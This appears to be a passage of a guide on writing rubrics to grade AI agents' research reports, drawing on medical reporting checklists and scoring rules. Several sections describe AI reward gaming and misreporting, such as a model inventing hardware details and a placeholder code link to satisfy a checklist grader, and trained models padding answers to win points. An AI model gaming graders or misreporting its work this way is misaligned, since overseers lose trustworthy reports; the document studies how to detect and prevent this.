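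**Rubric items can name specific values and thresholds.** "Uses recent prices" leaves the grader to decide what is recent. "Uses a diesel price from the last six months" sets the limit and would have caught the outdated price in the invented report. When the rubric's writer doesn't know the right value, the item can still specify the unit, the period and the conditions, so that a report can't give a range at 20 °C in place of one at −10 °C.

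**A note on what does not count.** The author imagines the laziest passage that a generous grader might accept and rules it out. In the bus example, the winter item might read (invented):

> The report states how many of the city's 200 buses drive further on a normal weekday than their range at −10 °C, and the number agrees with the supplied route data. It gets no credit for giving a percentage loss of range without a number of buses, saying that "some longer routes" may be affected, basing the number on the range in mild weather, or claiming that the fleet "has been assessed" without giving the result.

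The first exclusion rules out a partial answer, the second and fourth an implied one, and the third a related fact given in place of the required one. Writing such a note also tests the item, because if the office can't say what should fail, it probably hasn't decided what it wants.

### What splitting an item costs

Splitting compound items reduces grader error, but it gives every fragment a price of its own. Suppose the office starts with this invented item, worth 6 points: "Compares the purchase and running costs of both options and recommends the one with the lower total." It then splits the item into three, worth 2 points each:

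- States the purchase cost of each option.
- States the running cost of each option.
- Recommends the option with the lower total cost.

With the item split, a report that states both sets of costs but recommends the more expensive option earns 4 of the 6 points. Under the original item, a careful grader would have given it nothing, since the costs were only there to support the recommendation, while a careless grader might have given it all 6. Splitting the item prevents the careless grader's mistake, but it also guarantees partial credit for a report that failed at its purpose.

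This tradeoff is worthwhile when the fragments are useful separately. The office might want the purchase cost for its budget even if the recommendation is worthless. When the value lies in the connection between the parts, that connection needs its own item with most of the weight, and the bare figures should carry little or none. "Recommends the option with the lower total in the report's own cost table" is still a single requirement, but no isolated fact can satisfy it. Another remedy is to regroup the fragments when calculating the score. For example, *DEER* averages the coverage items and the quality items within a criterion separately before combining them, so that several easy coverage items can't outweigh one quality item.

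### When nobody has the answer

Correctness items need someone who knows what is correct. Writing the rubric for the lawsuit summaries in *EXPERTLONGBENCH* took over ten hours of expert time, and a skilled lawyer also needs more than ten hours to summarise one complex case. For *ProfBench*, a benchmark of professional work, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2026) had human experts judge more than 7,000 response-criterion pairs. In open research, even an expert may not know the answer.

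The objection holds for right-value items on the main question, but it is weaker for the rest of the rubric, because a delegator usually knows part of the answer. The transport office knows how many buses it runs, how far each drives and what it paid for diesel last month. Items that test those figures require no outside expert, and an agent that gets them wrong has based its conclusions on figures that don't describe the office's fleet.

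A grader can also check a report's reasoning without knowing the answer. Suppose the agent supplies this invented cost table for one bus over 12 years:

| | Electric | Diesel |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | €480,000 | €250,000 |
| Running cost per km | €0.30 | €0.60 |
| Distance over 12 years | 720,000 km | 720,000 km |
| Total | €696,000 | €682,000 |

Several correctness items can work from this table alone. One requires the totals to follow from the other rows. A spreadsheet can test this small part of the report by confirming that 480,000 + 0.30 × 720,000 = 696,000, but only if the rubric requires the agent to show its inputs, units and formulas. Similarly, *DEER* sets the standard that calculations should be transparent enough for a third party to reproduce. *AnalystBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional reports, suggests that such items would catch real faults. Its expert reviewers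 found that the generated reports kept facts and interpretation apart but often lacked quantitative precision and advice that a reader could act on.

Another item requires each quantity to have the same value wherever it appears. For example, a report is inconsistent if its executive summary gives a saving of €40,000 per electric bus but its table shows diesel as €14,000 cheaper. A grader who knows nothing about buses can notice this if instructed to compare the summary with the table.

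A derivation item then checks whether the recommendation follows. Diesel is cheaper in the table, so a report that recommends electric buses must give another reason, such as a limit on emissions, and say why it justifies the extra €14,000. A reversal item checks what would change the conclusion. Here a small change would be enough. If diesel's running cost rose from €0.60 to €0.62 per km, its total would be €696,400, and electric would be cheaper. A report that calls diesel "clearly the more economical choice" therefore draws an unjustified conclusion, even though its arithmetic is correct.

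Items about contrary evidence need more careful wording, since "acknowledges limitations" is a topic item that any agent can satisfy in a sentence. A stronger version requires the report to identify the best evidence against its recommendation, state what that evidence found, and explain, using the city's own conditions, why the recommendation stands or how it should change. Under the rule on compound items, those are three items, with most of the weight on the explanation. If another city withdrew its electric buses after one winter, the report should establish whether the cause was the cold, the chargers or the contract, and whether that cause applies here. The agent can still choose weak contrary evidence. The office can make that harder by searching for half an hour for cities that reversed such a decision and naming one in the rubric.

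Model graders had low agreement on the flawed-argument rules in *RubricAtlas*, which suggests that they may be poor at these judgements. This is another reason to write "the recommendation matches the lower total in the cost table, or the report states a reason for departing from it" instead of "the reasoning is sound".

None of these checks can detect a false input. If the agent invented the price of €480,000, the table would still add up, and the summary could still match it and the recommendation could still follow. The office can check the distance against its own records, but it needs outside sources to check the two purchase prices, the two running costs and the assumed 12-year life.

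## What reporting checklists in science have and have not improved

A journal editor cannot rerun a clinical trial and has only the written report to judge it by. Since the 1990s, medical journals have used checklists, called reporting guidelines, that set out what a paper on a given kind of study should tell its readers. CONSORT covers randomised trials, in which chance decides which treatment each patient gets. PRISMA covers systematic reviews, which collect and assess the existing studies on a question, and ARRIVE covers experiments on live animals. Researchers have tested whether these checklists work, sometimes by comparing papers with records of what the scientists did.

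### What a ticked item asserts

CONSORT first appeared in 1996. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) present the current 30-item version in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. They gathered proposed changes from the literature, asked more than 300 people to rate them in a survey, and agreed on the final list with 30 invited experts. They recommend that authors submit their manuscript with a completed checklist showing where the paper covers each item.

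The table takes two items from CONSORT and one from ARRIVE.

| Item | What a tick asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT 16a: "How sample size was determined, including all assumptions supporting the sample size calculation" | The paper explains how the researchers chose the number of patients | Whether the assumptions were realistic |
| CONSORT 20a: "Who was blinded after assignment to interventions" | The paper names the people who did not know which treatment a patient got | Whether the right people were on that list |
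| ARRIVE 9b: "Provide details of husbandry conditions" | The paper describes the animals' food, light, temperature and so on | Whether the conditions distorted the results |

A trial that blinded nobody can meet the second item by reporting that it blinded nobody. PRISMA similarly calls for the full search strategy for every database, and a review with a poor search meets that item if it describes the search completely.

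Almost all of these are presence items, though they cover methods rather than topics. One exception is CONSORT's item 29, which calls for an "interpretation consistent with results", so a reader has to compare the two. CONSORT is meant to make a trial's methods visible so that readers can assess them. Hopewell and colleagues state that it is "not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument".

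### Whether papers report more

Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane systematic review that combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials and found that journals endorsing CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 checklist items. They add that this does not prove that endorsement caused the difference. Endorsing journals may also have stricter editors or attract more careful authors. Moher, Jones and Lepage (2001) partly addressed this problem by comparing papers from before and after CONSORT in three journals that adopted it early, using the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had not formally adopted it, as a comparator. They also found that CONSORT was associated with better reports.

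Better reporting could still be very incomplete. *A descriptive analysis of a representative sample of pediatric randomized controlled trials* examined 300 trials published in 2007, more than ten years after CONSORT appeared. Only three adequately addressed all 22 items of the version then in force, and the typical paper fully addressed 15. The item on who generated the random sequence and who enrolled and assigned the patients was not adequately addressed in 76.3% of the papers. Readers need that information to judge whether someone could have steered healthier patients towards one treatment.

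*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested a checklist requirement. In the trial, known as IICARus, *PLOS ONE* randomly assigned 1,689 newly submitted animal studies either to its normal process or to one that required authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page on which the manuscript addressed each item. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the experiment. The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts. Two trained assessors, who did not know which group a paper came from, scored each accepted manuscript on 108 questions covering ARRIVE's 38 subitems, and a third settled their disagreements.

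| | Normal process | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that met every subitem | 0% | 0% |
| Median share of subitems met | 36.8% | 39.5% |
| Papers that reported husbandry conditions | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Papers that explained the number of animals | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Papers that reported whether they assigned animals at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Papers that reported blinded assessment of outcomes | 18.8% | 19.2% |

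Husbandry was the only one of the 38 subitems with a statistically significant improvement. The figures for random assignment and blinding come from an exploratory analysis without significance tests, so the apparent gain in random assignment needs confirmation. One plausible reason for the pattern is that an author can add the cage temperature to a finished manuscript in one sentence, while an author who did not blind the assessors can only admit it or leave the subject out.

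Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. Hair and colleagues think this may explain the weak effect, and they point to ten *Nature* journals where a mandatory checklist at the first revision was associated with better reporting. The journal's request for a checklist also raised the median time a manuscript spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

Without such a comparison, a checklist can contradict the paper it accompanies. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 animal studies from 2018, only three of which came with a checklist. The claims on these lists did not always match the papers. For example, information on the animals' health was missing or marked "not relevant". Three checklists are too few to show how common such mismatches are, but they show why someone still has to check the claims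 in an agent's completed list.

IICARus applied a strict standard, and other studies apply softer ones. *Quality of interventional animal experiments in Chinese journals* counted a subitem as met if a paper reported any part of it, so the two studies' percentages can't be compared. Even trained assessors in IICARus sometimes disagreed. Cohen's kappa was 0.90 for whether the title named the species, but −0.03, slightly worse than chance, for whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one test. Both items only require checking whether something is present, which is easy if the assessor knows exactly what to look for, but the phrase "unit of analysis" evidently wasn't specific enough.

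### Reported methods and actual methods

*Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* (Soares, Daniels and colleagues, 2004) compared papers with the trials' research protocols to find out whether a poor report means a poor trial. It covered all 56 published late-stage trials that the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, an American cancer research group, had completed since 1968. The group's statistical office verified the data. The percentages refer to the 58 papers from these trials.

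| Method | Actually used | Reported in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment: staff who enrol patients can't foresee the next assignment | 100% | 41% |
| Intention-to-treat analysis: patients count in the group they were assigned to | 83% | 69% |
| Sample size calculated in advance | 76% | 16% |
| Account of patients who dropped out | 91% | 91% |

A grader who counted missing information as a fault would have marked down 34 of the 58 papers for allocation concealment, even though the trial behind each of those papers had concealed allocation.

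These trials were unusually well run. The group had public funding, and its protocols had to pass several rounds of review before a trial could start. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not be representative, and they describe an earlier study of 63 breast cancer trials that concluded the opposite, that faulty reports reflected faulty methods. In a letter replying to them, *Quality of randomised controlled trials*, Handoll (2004) also objected that trial methods are not good in every discipline.

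Papers can also report a method that the researchers never used. *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals* reports that only about 7% of the studies described as randomised trials met the criteria for real randomisation. It also describes a research group that contacted the researchers behind 77 such papers and found that two of the trials were properly randomised. All 77 papers would have met a checklist item that only required them to describe the study as randomised.

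This is probably a closer parallel than the cancer trials for an agent that has read the rubric. Most of the cancer researchers' omissions brought them no advantage, but an agent gains points by writing that it "systematically reviewed the experience of comparable cities". It can write that just as easily after reading one news article.

Reporting and quality are related, however. *Quality of reporting of randomized trials as a measure of methodologic quality* (Huwiler-Müntener, Jüni and colleagues, 2002) scored 60 papers on a 25-item scale based on CONSORT and separately assessed their allocation concealment, blinding and use of intention-to-treat analysis. Of the 18 papers with high reporting scores, 89% had adequate blinding and 72% used intention-to-treat analysis, compared with 70% and 39% of the 23 papers with low scores. But only eight of the 18 high-scoring papers had adequate allocation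 concealment. The median reporting score was also almost the same for trials that used intention-to-treat analysis (15.0) and trials that analysed patients by the treatment they received (14.5), so a high score was weak evidence of a sound trial. The study judged methods from the published papers, so unlike Soares and colleagues it could not detect methods that researchers had used but not reported.

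More recently, *Characteristics and research waste of immunotherapy randomized clinical trials* examined 74 published trials. By its standard, 62 were adequately reported, but 37 of the 74 had at least one avoidable design flaw. At least 25 of the adequately reported trials therefore had such a flaw, even if all 12 inadequately reported trials did too.

### Why assessors gave up the total score

For years, many reviewers who combined trials decided which ones to trust by using quality scales, which award points for features of a trial and add them up. Jüni and colleagues (1999) tested how much the choice of scale matters by using each of 25 published scales to sort the same 17 trials into high and low quality. The trials compared two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery.

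With six of the scales, only the low-quality trials showed a significant advantage for the newer form of heparin, and with seven others, only the high-quality trials did. The remaining twelve gave similar estimates for both groups. A reviewer who trusted only high-quality trials could have reached either conclusion about the drug, depending on the scale. The total scores were not significantly associated with the size of the treatment effect, but whether the people assessing the outcome knew who had received which treatment was. Trials in which they knew exaggerated the benefit by an average of 35%, although this estimate was imprecise (95% confidence interval 1% to 57%).

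Totals can mislead partly because they mix different kinds of merit. *Quality of studies included*, drawing on Cochrane's 2005 handbook, notes that many scales give points for a sample size calculation, which concerns the precision of a result, or for clearly described entry criteria, which help readers decide where the result applies. Neither makes the result less biased. A high total can also hide missing essentials. *The quality of reporting of RCTs* scored 23 trials of pain treatment after surgery. Papers in the top quarter by total score reported, on average, only one of three key methods: allocation concealment, blinding and intention-to-treat analysis. The bus report reached 75% in much the same way.

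Cochrane's response was a risk-of-bias tool with no total score. For each way a trial can go wrong, the assessor judges the risk to be low, high or unclear and records the passage or reason that supports the judgement. *Qianggu capsule for the treatment of primary osteoporosis* shows the results for a set of Chinese trials in a table, with separate columns for how the researchers generated the random sequence, concealed the allocation, blinded patients and assessors, handled missing data and chose which results to report. Most of the entries are "unclear" because the trial papers did not give the necessary details.

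*Therapeutic Efficacy and Safety of Paeoniae Radix Rubra Formulae in Relieving Hyperbilirubinemia*, a review of 15 hepatitis trials, shows the benefit. All 15 papers mentioned random allocation, but only two described an appropriate method for it, so an item that checked only whether a paper mentioned the topic would have given them all full marks. The tool also has a separate verdict for unreported methods, which keeps the assessor from treating them as either sound or faulty. But the tool can't recover what a paper leaves out. An assessor who had only the cancer group's papers would still have written "unclear" for concealment in more than half of them. The 2019 revision uses "some concerns" as its middle category and leads the assessor to each judgement through a series of set questions.

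A feature may not matter in every field, even when assessors judge it separately from the others. *Quality of studies included* also describes a 2002 analysis of 276 trials that found no association between the size of the treatment effect and either double blinding or allocation concealment. Assessors still have to decide which faults could have changed the particular result they are judging.

AMSTAR 2, a 2017 tool for assessing systematic reviews, settles part of that decision in advance. Its developers treat seven of its 16 questions as critical, including whether the reviewers wrote a protocol beforehand, searched the literature adequately and took account of bias in the studies they included. One failure on a critical question limits the assessor's confidence in the review to "low", and more than one makes it "critically low", however good the rest is. The tool does not produce a total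 score. A review that satisfied 14 of the 16 questions would score 88% on an ordinary checklist, but AMSTAR 2 would put it in the lowest category if the two failures were the literature search and the treatment of bias. The critical questions work much like must-pass items, except that a failure lowers confidence in the work instead of causing its rejection. The developers allow assessors to change the list of critical questions to suit the subject.

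### Models that fill in and check the lists

Completing a checklist by hand is tedious, and language models can now do it in seconds. *CheckSupport* (Tripathi, Enwerem and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs a small open model on an ordinary computer. The tool chooses a suitable checklist from the first 2,000 characters of a manuscript, extracts the relevant passages for each section, and answers the items one at a time. The model is instructed to say when the manuscript lacks the required information. On papers about AI in radiology, the tool chose the same checklist category as experts 90% of the time and answered 88% of items correctly, taking an average of 12.5 seconds per manuscript. The researchers saw no invented content in the answers.

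"Correct" here means that the model's answer matched an expert's about what the paper reported. If a paper described a sample size calculation based on absurd assumptions, the model could summarise it faithfully and be scored as correct. Errors were most common where a method was only implied or its details were scattered across several sections. Tools like this can reduce the work of finding omissions, but they do not assess whether the reported methods are sound.

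Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, had GPT-4 verify the checklists that authors had submitted with papers for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. They compared its answers with labels from one graduate student, who deferred to the authors' answers when unfamiliar with the details, so the labels relied partly on the self-reports that GPT-4 was supposed to verify. In separate tests, GPT-4 found deliberately planted errors in more than half of a set of short papers when told to look for errors. When asked to pick the stronger of two abstracts, in ten pairs with a clear difference, it did no better than chance. Its success with planted errors suggests that asking a specific question can help, although the samples were small and the model is now several generations old.

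NeurIPS then tried the idea on live submissions in 2024. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant, also based on GPT-4, that authors could choose to use before submitting. The conference's checklist has 15 questions, such as whether the paper reports error bars or gives access to its code. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. For each question, the assistant read the answer, the justification, the official guidelines and the paper, then wrote feedback and gave a score.

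Authors made 234 submissions to the assistant, which marked at least eight of the 15 questions as needing improvement every time. Of the 63 authors who answered a survey before and after using it, 70% found it useful. Among 52 comments on problems, the most common complaints were inaccuracy (20) and excessive strictness (14). One author who had discussed a thought experiment was asked for details of the experimental setup.

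In 35 survey responses, authors described specific changes they planned to make after the feedback. In 14 of these they planned to improve the justifications on the checklist, and in only six they planned to add details about experiments, data or computing resources to the paper. When authors changed a justification before submitting a paper a second time, they more than doubled its length over half the time. The assistant's verdict improved for 13% of the questions with a changed justification, compared with 7% where the author had changed neither answer nor justification. The difference is small and uncertain, and authors could have revised the paper as well.

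Goldberg and colleagues therefore tested whether authors could satisfy the assistant without improving the paper. They gave another model, GPT-4o, the original checklist answers and told it to rewrite only the justifications. It had three attempts, received the assistant's feedback after each, and kept the highest-scoring version for each question. The assistant then scored the chosen versions again, three times for each of the 234 submissions, so that one lucky score could not decide the result.

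Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. When the researchers read the new justifications, they found a description of computing hardware that was not in the paper and a placeholder web address presented as the code repository. The assistant had given both full marks. It could have checked the hardware description against the paper's text, but it could not open web links to check the address.

The training experiments left open whether a few rounds of feedback are enough for an agent to learn what a grader will wrongly accept. Here, three rounds raised the scores while the paper stayed the same. However, the rewriting model was instructed to do this, and an agent with honest instructions might behave differently. Both models are also old (GPT-4 is from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024). A current grader would probably catch the invented hardware more often, but it still couldn't verify a repository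 it can't open.

### The case for reporting methods anyway

Presence items about methods have defenders, even though the evidence so far might suggest that the items are worth little. The defenders argue that readers can criticise a method only if the paper describes it. Douglas Altman, a statistician quoted by Hopewell and colleagues, said in 1996 that "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". Hopewell and colleagues add that transparent reports can reveal deficiencies in research and give a better idea of how common and serious they are.

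Several findings above depended on such reports. Jüni and colleagues could discover that open assessment of outcomes exaggerated the benefit of heparin only because reviewers could tell which trials had assessed outcomes openly. The assessor of the 15 hepatitis trials could doubt 13 of them because the assessor knew where the missing description should have been. The cancer group's good trials did not get the credit they had earned because the papers did not describe allocation concealment.

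This defence applies to an item only if the answer helps someone find a fault. "Discusses range in winter" does not, since the passage that satisfies it may contain nothing to check. Three invented items for the bus report, modelled on the reporting guidelines, would do better:

- Lists the cities whose experience with electric buses the agent looked up, and the reason for leaving out any of them.
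- States each cost that the agent estimated because it could not find a figure.
- States any change to the period, the bus model or the prices after the first cost comparison, with the reason.

The third item follows CONSORT's item 10, under which a trial report should list important changes made after the trial began. If the agent first compared costs over ten years, found diesel cheaper, and then moved to a longer period that favoured electric buses, the office needs to know. These items show the office where to check the report, but they don't show that the report is right, so they should add little to its score.

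Checklists also have to let people admit weaknesses without being penalised for it. The NeurIPS guidelines tell authors that reviewers will be instructed not to penalise honesty about limitations. If the bus rubric deducted points for every estimated cost, the agent would have a reason to present its estimates as findings.

An agent can invent an account of its methods, just as some of the self-described randomised trials did. But the transport office may be able to check the account, which few readers of a medical paper can do. Many agents keep a log of their searches and the pages they opened, and the office can use it as Soares and colleagues used protocols. If the report lists eight cities and the log shows searches for only two, the office has found a discrepancy that it could not have seen from the report alone.

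## Combining items: weights, penalties and must-pass conditions

Even with well-written items and a grader that makes no mistakes, the transport office has to turn eight verdicts into one decision. If it adds up the points, a good result on one item can make up for a bad result on another. *A totally non-compensatory multi-criteria method for evaluating and improving level of satisfaction* (2025), a study of airport terminals, calls this "compensatory" scoring. Compensation makes sense between items of similar importance. A thin passage on charging sites may matter little if the report is excellent on winter range. But a correct purchase cost can't replace sound advice, and in the invented bus report the easy items made up for most of the points lost on the recommendation.

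The office could give the recommendation more weight, but the item would need more than 15 points, more than all the other items combined, to bring a report that fails only this item below 50%. Changing the rule for combining the verdicts is more direct.

### Four rules, two reports

A second invented report recommends what its cost comparison supports, but it cites only nine sources, names one risk instead of two and has no executive summary. It loses 5 points, as many as the first report loses for its contradictory recommendation.

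| Rule (invented example) | First report: contradicts its own costs | Second report: sound advice, minor gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 75% | 75% |
| Sum with a penalty of −4 for citing a source that does not exist | 55% if it cites one, otherwise 75% | 75% |
| Recommendation is a must-pass item | 0%, rejected | 75% |
| Groups that count only when every item in them holds | 45% | 55% |

Both reports get the same score under the plain sum. The penalty separates their scores only if the first report contains an invented source, which is unrelated to its bad advice.

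A must-pass item rejects the deliverable if it fails, whatever the other scores. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for agents, expresses the rule as a multiplication:

$$\text{score}=G\cdot\frac{\sum_i w_i\,g_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

$G$ is 1 if every must-pass item holds and 0 otherwise. In *DeliverBench* (2026), which covers professional projects, must-pass items have a weight of zero, so passing them earns no points, and the grader checks them separately. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) uses must-pass items to deny credit to work that looks close to correct but fails a key requirement. For example, when an agent programs a milling machine, it gets no credit for the shape of the part unless a check first confirms that the tool never collides with or gouges anything.

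The fourth rule sorts the items into groups and gives each group the total weight $W_k$ of its items:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in k} g_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

The product is 1 only if every item in group $k$ holds. Suppose the office puts the purchase cost, running cost and recommendation in one group (11 points); range, charging sites and risks in a second (6 points); and the sources and summary in a third (3 points). The first report fails the first group, so it loses the points for its two cost figures and scores 9/20. The second report keeps the first group's 11 points but loses the other 9, even though it covered range and charging properly.

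Grouping also changes which improvements are worth making. Under the plain sum, stating the purchase cost always adds 15 percentage points and giving a supported recommendation always adds 25. Suppose an agent gets each cost figure right 90% of the time and the recommendation right only 20% of the time, independently. Under the group rule, getting the purchase cost right adds an average of 0.55 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 10 percentage points, while getting the recommendation right adds an average of 0.55 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 45.

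A related method makes the score for one item depend on another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticises the plain sum for treating a rubric as an unordered list and ignoring such dependencies. In the bus rubric, "states the saving per bus" could earn points only if the report also gives both costs.

Models often miss the decisive items. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe a test by Ismail and colleagues with 184 items written by clinicians. Leading models scored 80% to 90% on simple, low-stakes items but met only 32.4% to 41.7% of the items the clinicians considered essential for safety. The test used only five scenarios, which the clinicians deliberately made difficult. Jiang and colleagues conclude that missing a safety-critical item should cap the score, which is a milder version of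 the must-pass rule. With a cap of 40%, the first bus report would score 40% instead of zero.

### Training on a sum and training on groups

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested how the combining rule affects a model trained on the score. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with about 30 items each, then used HealthBench to measure coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the items written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' items, not used in training. These measure whether the answer gets the decision right for this person, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

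Their own method, ProRubric, has a model sort the items into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short description. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 items became four groups: recognising an emergency, possible causes, tests to expect and clear communication. Each description ends with a failure clause, a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. The emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

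| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Plain sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum with new weights, including triple weight for critical items | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups with the items' original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall mark from a grader that reads the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

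The model trained on the plain sum answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' items for that case, one of which warns against burying the referral in text. The ProRubric model wrote 5,277 characters and met both. Neither shortening the answers nor using the new weights restored appropriateness on its own, which is a reason to doubt that a delegator can restore it by giving the recommendation more points.

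Putting the original items into groups recovered about a third of the loss. Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed their similar reversal on faults that rubrics leave out, but here the items kept their wording and only the rule for combining them changed. The improvement does not seem to come from strictness, since a version with partial credit for each group reached 36.3 and a single overall mark did as well as ProRubric. The researchers therefore don't claim that all-or-nothing groups are best, though in all the better versions no item earned points by itself.

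### The edit test

The researchers also measured what each rule rewards by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how much the score changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Plain sum | Groups, original wording | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Names only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
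| Recommends an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Deletes the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Rephrases without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the plain sum, an answer could lose its most important advice, name one extra item and still score 6 points higher. Deleting the advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points, which is hardly distinguishable from noise, since rephrasing alone moved the score by about a point. This matters to a delegator even if nobody trained the agent on the score, because it shows what the score rewards in a finished text.

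The test also shows a limit of grouping. Even with failure clauses, deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 2.2 points. One possible reason is that many of the small model's answers had already failed the relevant group, so the deletion couldn't lower that group's score further. If a report without a supported recommendation must never pass, the office needs a must-pass item for the recommendation.

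### Why the grouped model still fell short

ProRubric scores 36.8 on appropriateness, well below the untrained model's 54.1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains the gap as a trade-off between appropriateness and coverage. In its account, the untrained model scores well on appropriateness because its cautious answers leave out most of what the rubrics require, and a model that covers more must lose some appropriateness.

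Another result in the same paper counts against that explanation, because it shows that the trade-off was avoidable even for a model of this size. The researchers also trained the model to imitate good answers, each the best of six by rubric score. That model reached 66.3 on appropriateness and covered slightly more than ProRubric, so it beat the untrained model on both measures. However, in an 8-billion-parameter version, imitation lowered the score on a difficult science test by 12 points.

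The paper's second explanation fits better. The group scores are still added together, so extra material can earn points, and ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. When the researchers added one item requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness rose to 43.1 with no loss of coverage. They don't count this item as part of their method because it checks nearly the same thing as the physicians' items.

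The scores also come from the model that wrote the groups, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although groups written by another model gave a similar result. Without a rubric, the judges disagreed about whether ProRubric was an improvement. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%.

### Designing penalty items

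The medical rubrics had no item against unnecessary tests, so recommending one did not lower the score under the plain sum. Penalty items fill such gaps. They suit faults that an otherwise complete report can contain, such as an invented source, a figure that contradicts the supplied data or advice that would break the law.

*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 649 Chinese legal questions with 12,337 expert-written items, each worth between −10 and +10 points. One question concerns a man whose friend gave him money and later sued him, claiming it was a loan. An answer loses 8 points if it accepts without question that the two had agreed on a loan, and 6 points if it advises the man to admit to the loan in return for lower interest. These two items each name a specific mistake that a lawyer could expect in an answer to this question.

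The size of a penalty should depend on how many points the fault can gain. In the bus rubric, an invented source can help a report reach fifteen sources and gain 2 points. If the grader detects such a source half the time, a 4-point penalty deducts 2 points on average, which only cancels the gain. The penalty applies only once, so a second invented source loses no further points. The office could deduct points for each invented source, or make the existence of every source a must-pass condition.

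Graders can also get the sign of a penalty item wrong. "Yes" means the fault is present, but a grader may answer "yes" because the report is good. With the −4 penalty, reversing the answers would lower a clean report from 75% to 55% and leave one with an invented source at 75%. HealthBench's instructions to graders, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reproduces, warn that "a good response should be classified as false" on such items. LexRubric's instructions give two worked examples and a long explanation, then state whether the current item is negative. Its grader agreed with legal experts on 79.36% of items (Cohen's kappa 0.589), but this figure combines positive and negative items, so it doesn't show how often the sign causes errors.

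A penalty item is easier to grade if it describes a fault the grader can look for in the text, such as "Cites a source that does not exist." Giving "All sources exist" a negative weight would take points from reports whose sources are all real, and "fails to avoid invented sources" makes the grader work through a double negative. LexRubric's instructions tell graders to ignore any part of a negative item that mentions what a good answer would do, but it is simpler to leave that part out of the item.

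The office could avoid the sign problem by writing a positive item instead, "every cited source exists". But that would give points to every report without the fault, including one that says nothing useful. A must-pass item avoids this because it can reject a report without adding to its score.

Penalty items and failure clauses cover only the faults that the office has thought of, however well it words them. In the bus example, a penalty for invented sources does not apply to the outdated diesel price, because that price comes from a real source.

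### Wrong answers and missing answers

With yes-or-no grading, a report that gives a wrong purchase cost can fail the item and lose the same 3 points as a report that gives none. The wrong cost can do more harm, because the office can see when a figure is missing but may act on a wrong one.

Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, built this difference into the scoring of GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 everyday questions about photographs. The grader chooses between four verdicts: an answer can meet an item ($M$), meet it partly ($P$), leave it out ($S$) or contradict it ($C$). The letters below stand for the number of items with each verdict:

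$$s=\frac{M+0.5P-2C}{M+P+S+2C}$$

A hypothetical report that gets two of four facts right and omits the others scores 2/4, or 50%. If it gets the other two wrong instead, it scores (2 − 4)/(2 + 4), or −33%. A report with three facts right and one wrong scores 20%, less than the report that omitted two. An office that can easily check facts might find that too harsh and choose a milder penalty than −2.

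GAMUT calculates this score separately for critical, valuable and background items, then combines the three with fixed weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so that many background items can't outweigh a few critical ones. If the office treats its three groups as these levels, the first bus report scores 80% if the grader counts the recommendation as missing and 40% if the grader counts it as a contradiction. The fixed weights alone have little effect here because the report meets two of the three critical items, but the heavier penalty for a contradiction halves its score.

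In the tests, omissions were far more common than contradictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 58.7%, with 29.2% of items missing and 4.1% contradicted. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted fewer items, 2.6%, but omitted 38.6% and scored 53.1%. A delegator who saw only the two total scores would not know that Claude made fewer false statements. Jiang and colleagues prefer to report completeness and correctness separately for reasons like this.

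### What strict rules cost

If a grader wrongly fails a must-pass item, the whole report is rejected, whereas under a plain sum the same mistake loses only that item's points. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of the items that a report meets, and the errors are independent, a flawless report has an 86% chance of passing three must-pass items and a 60% chance of passing ten.

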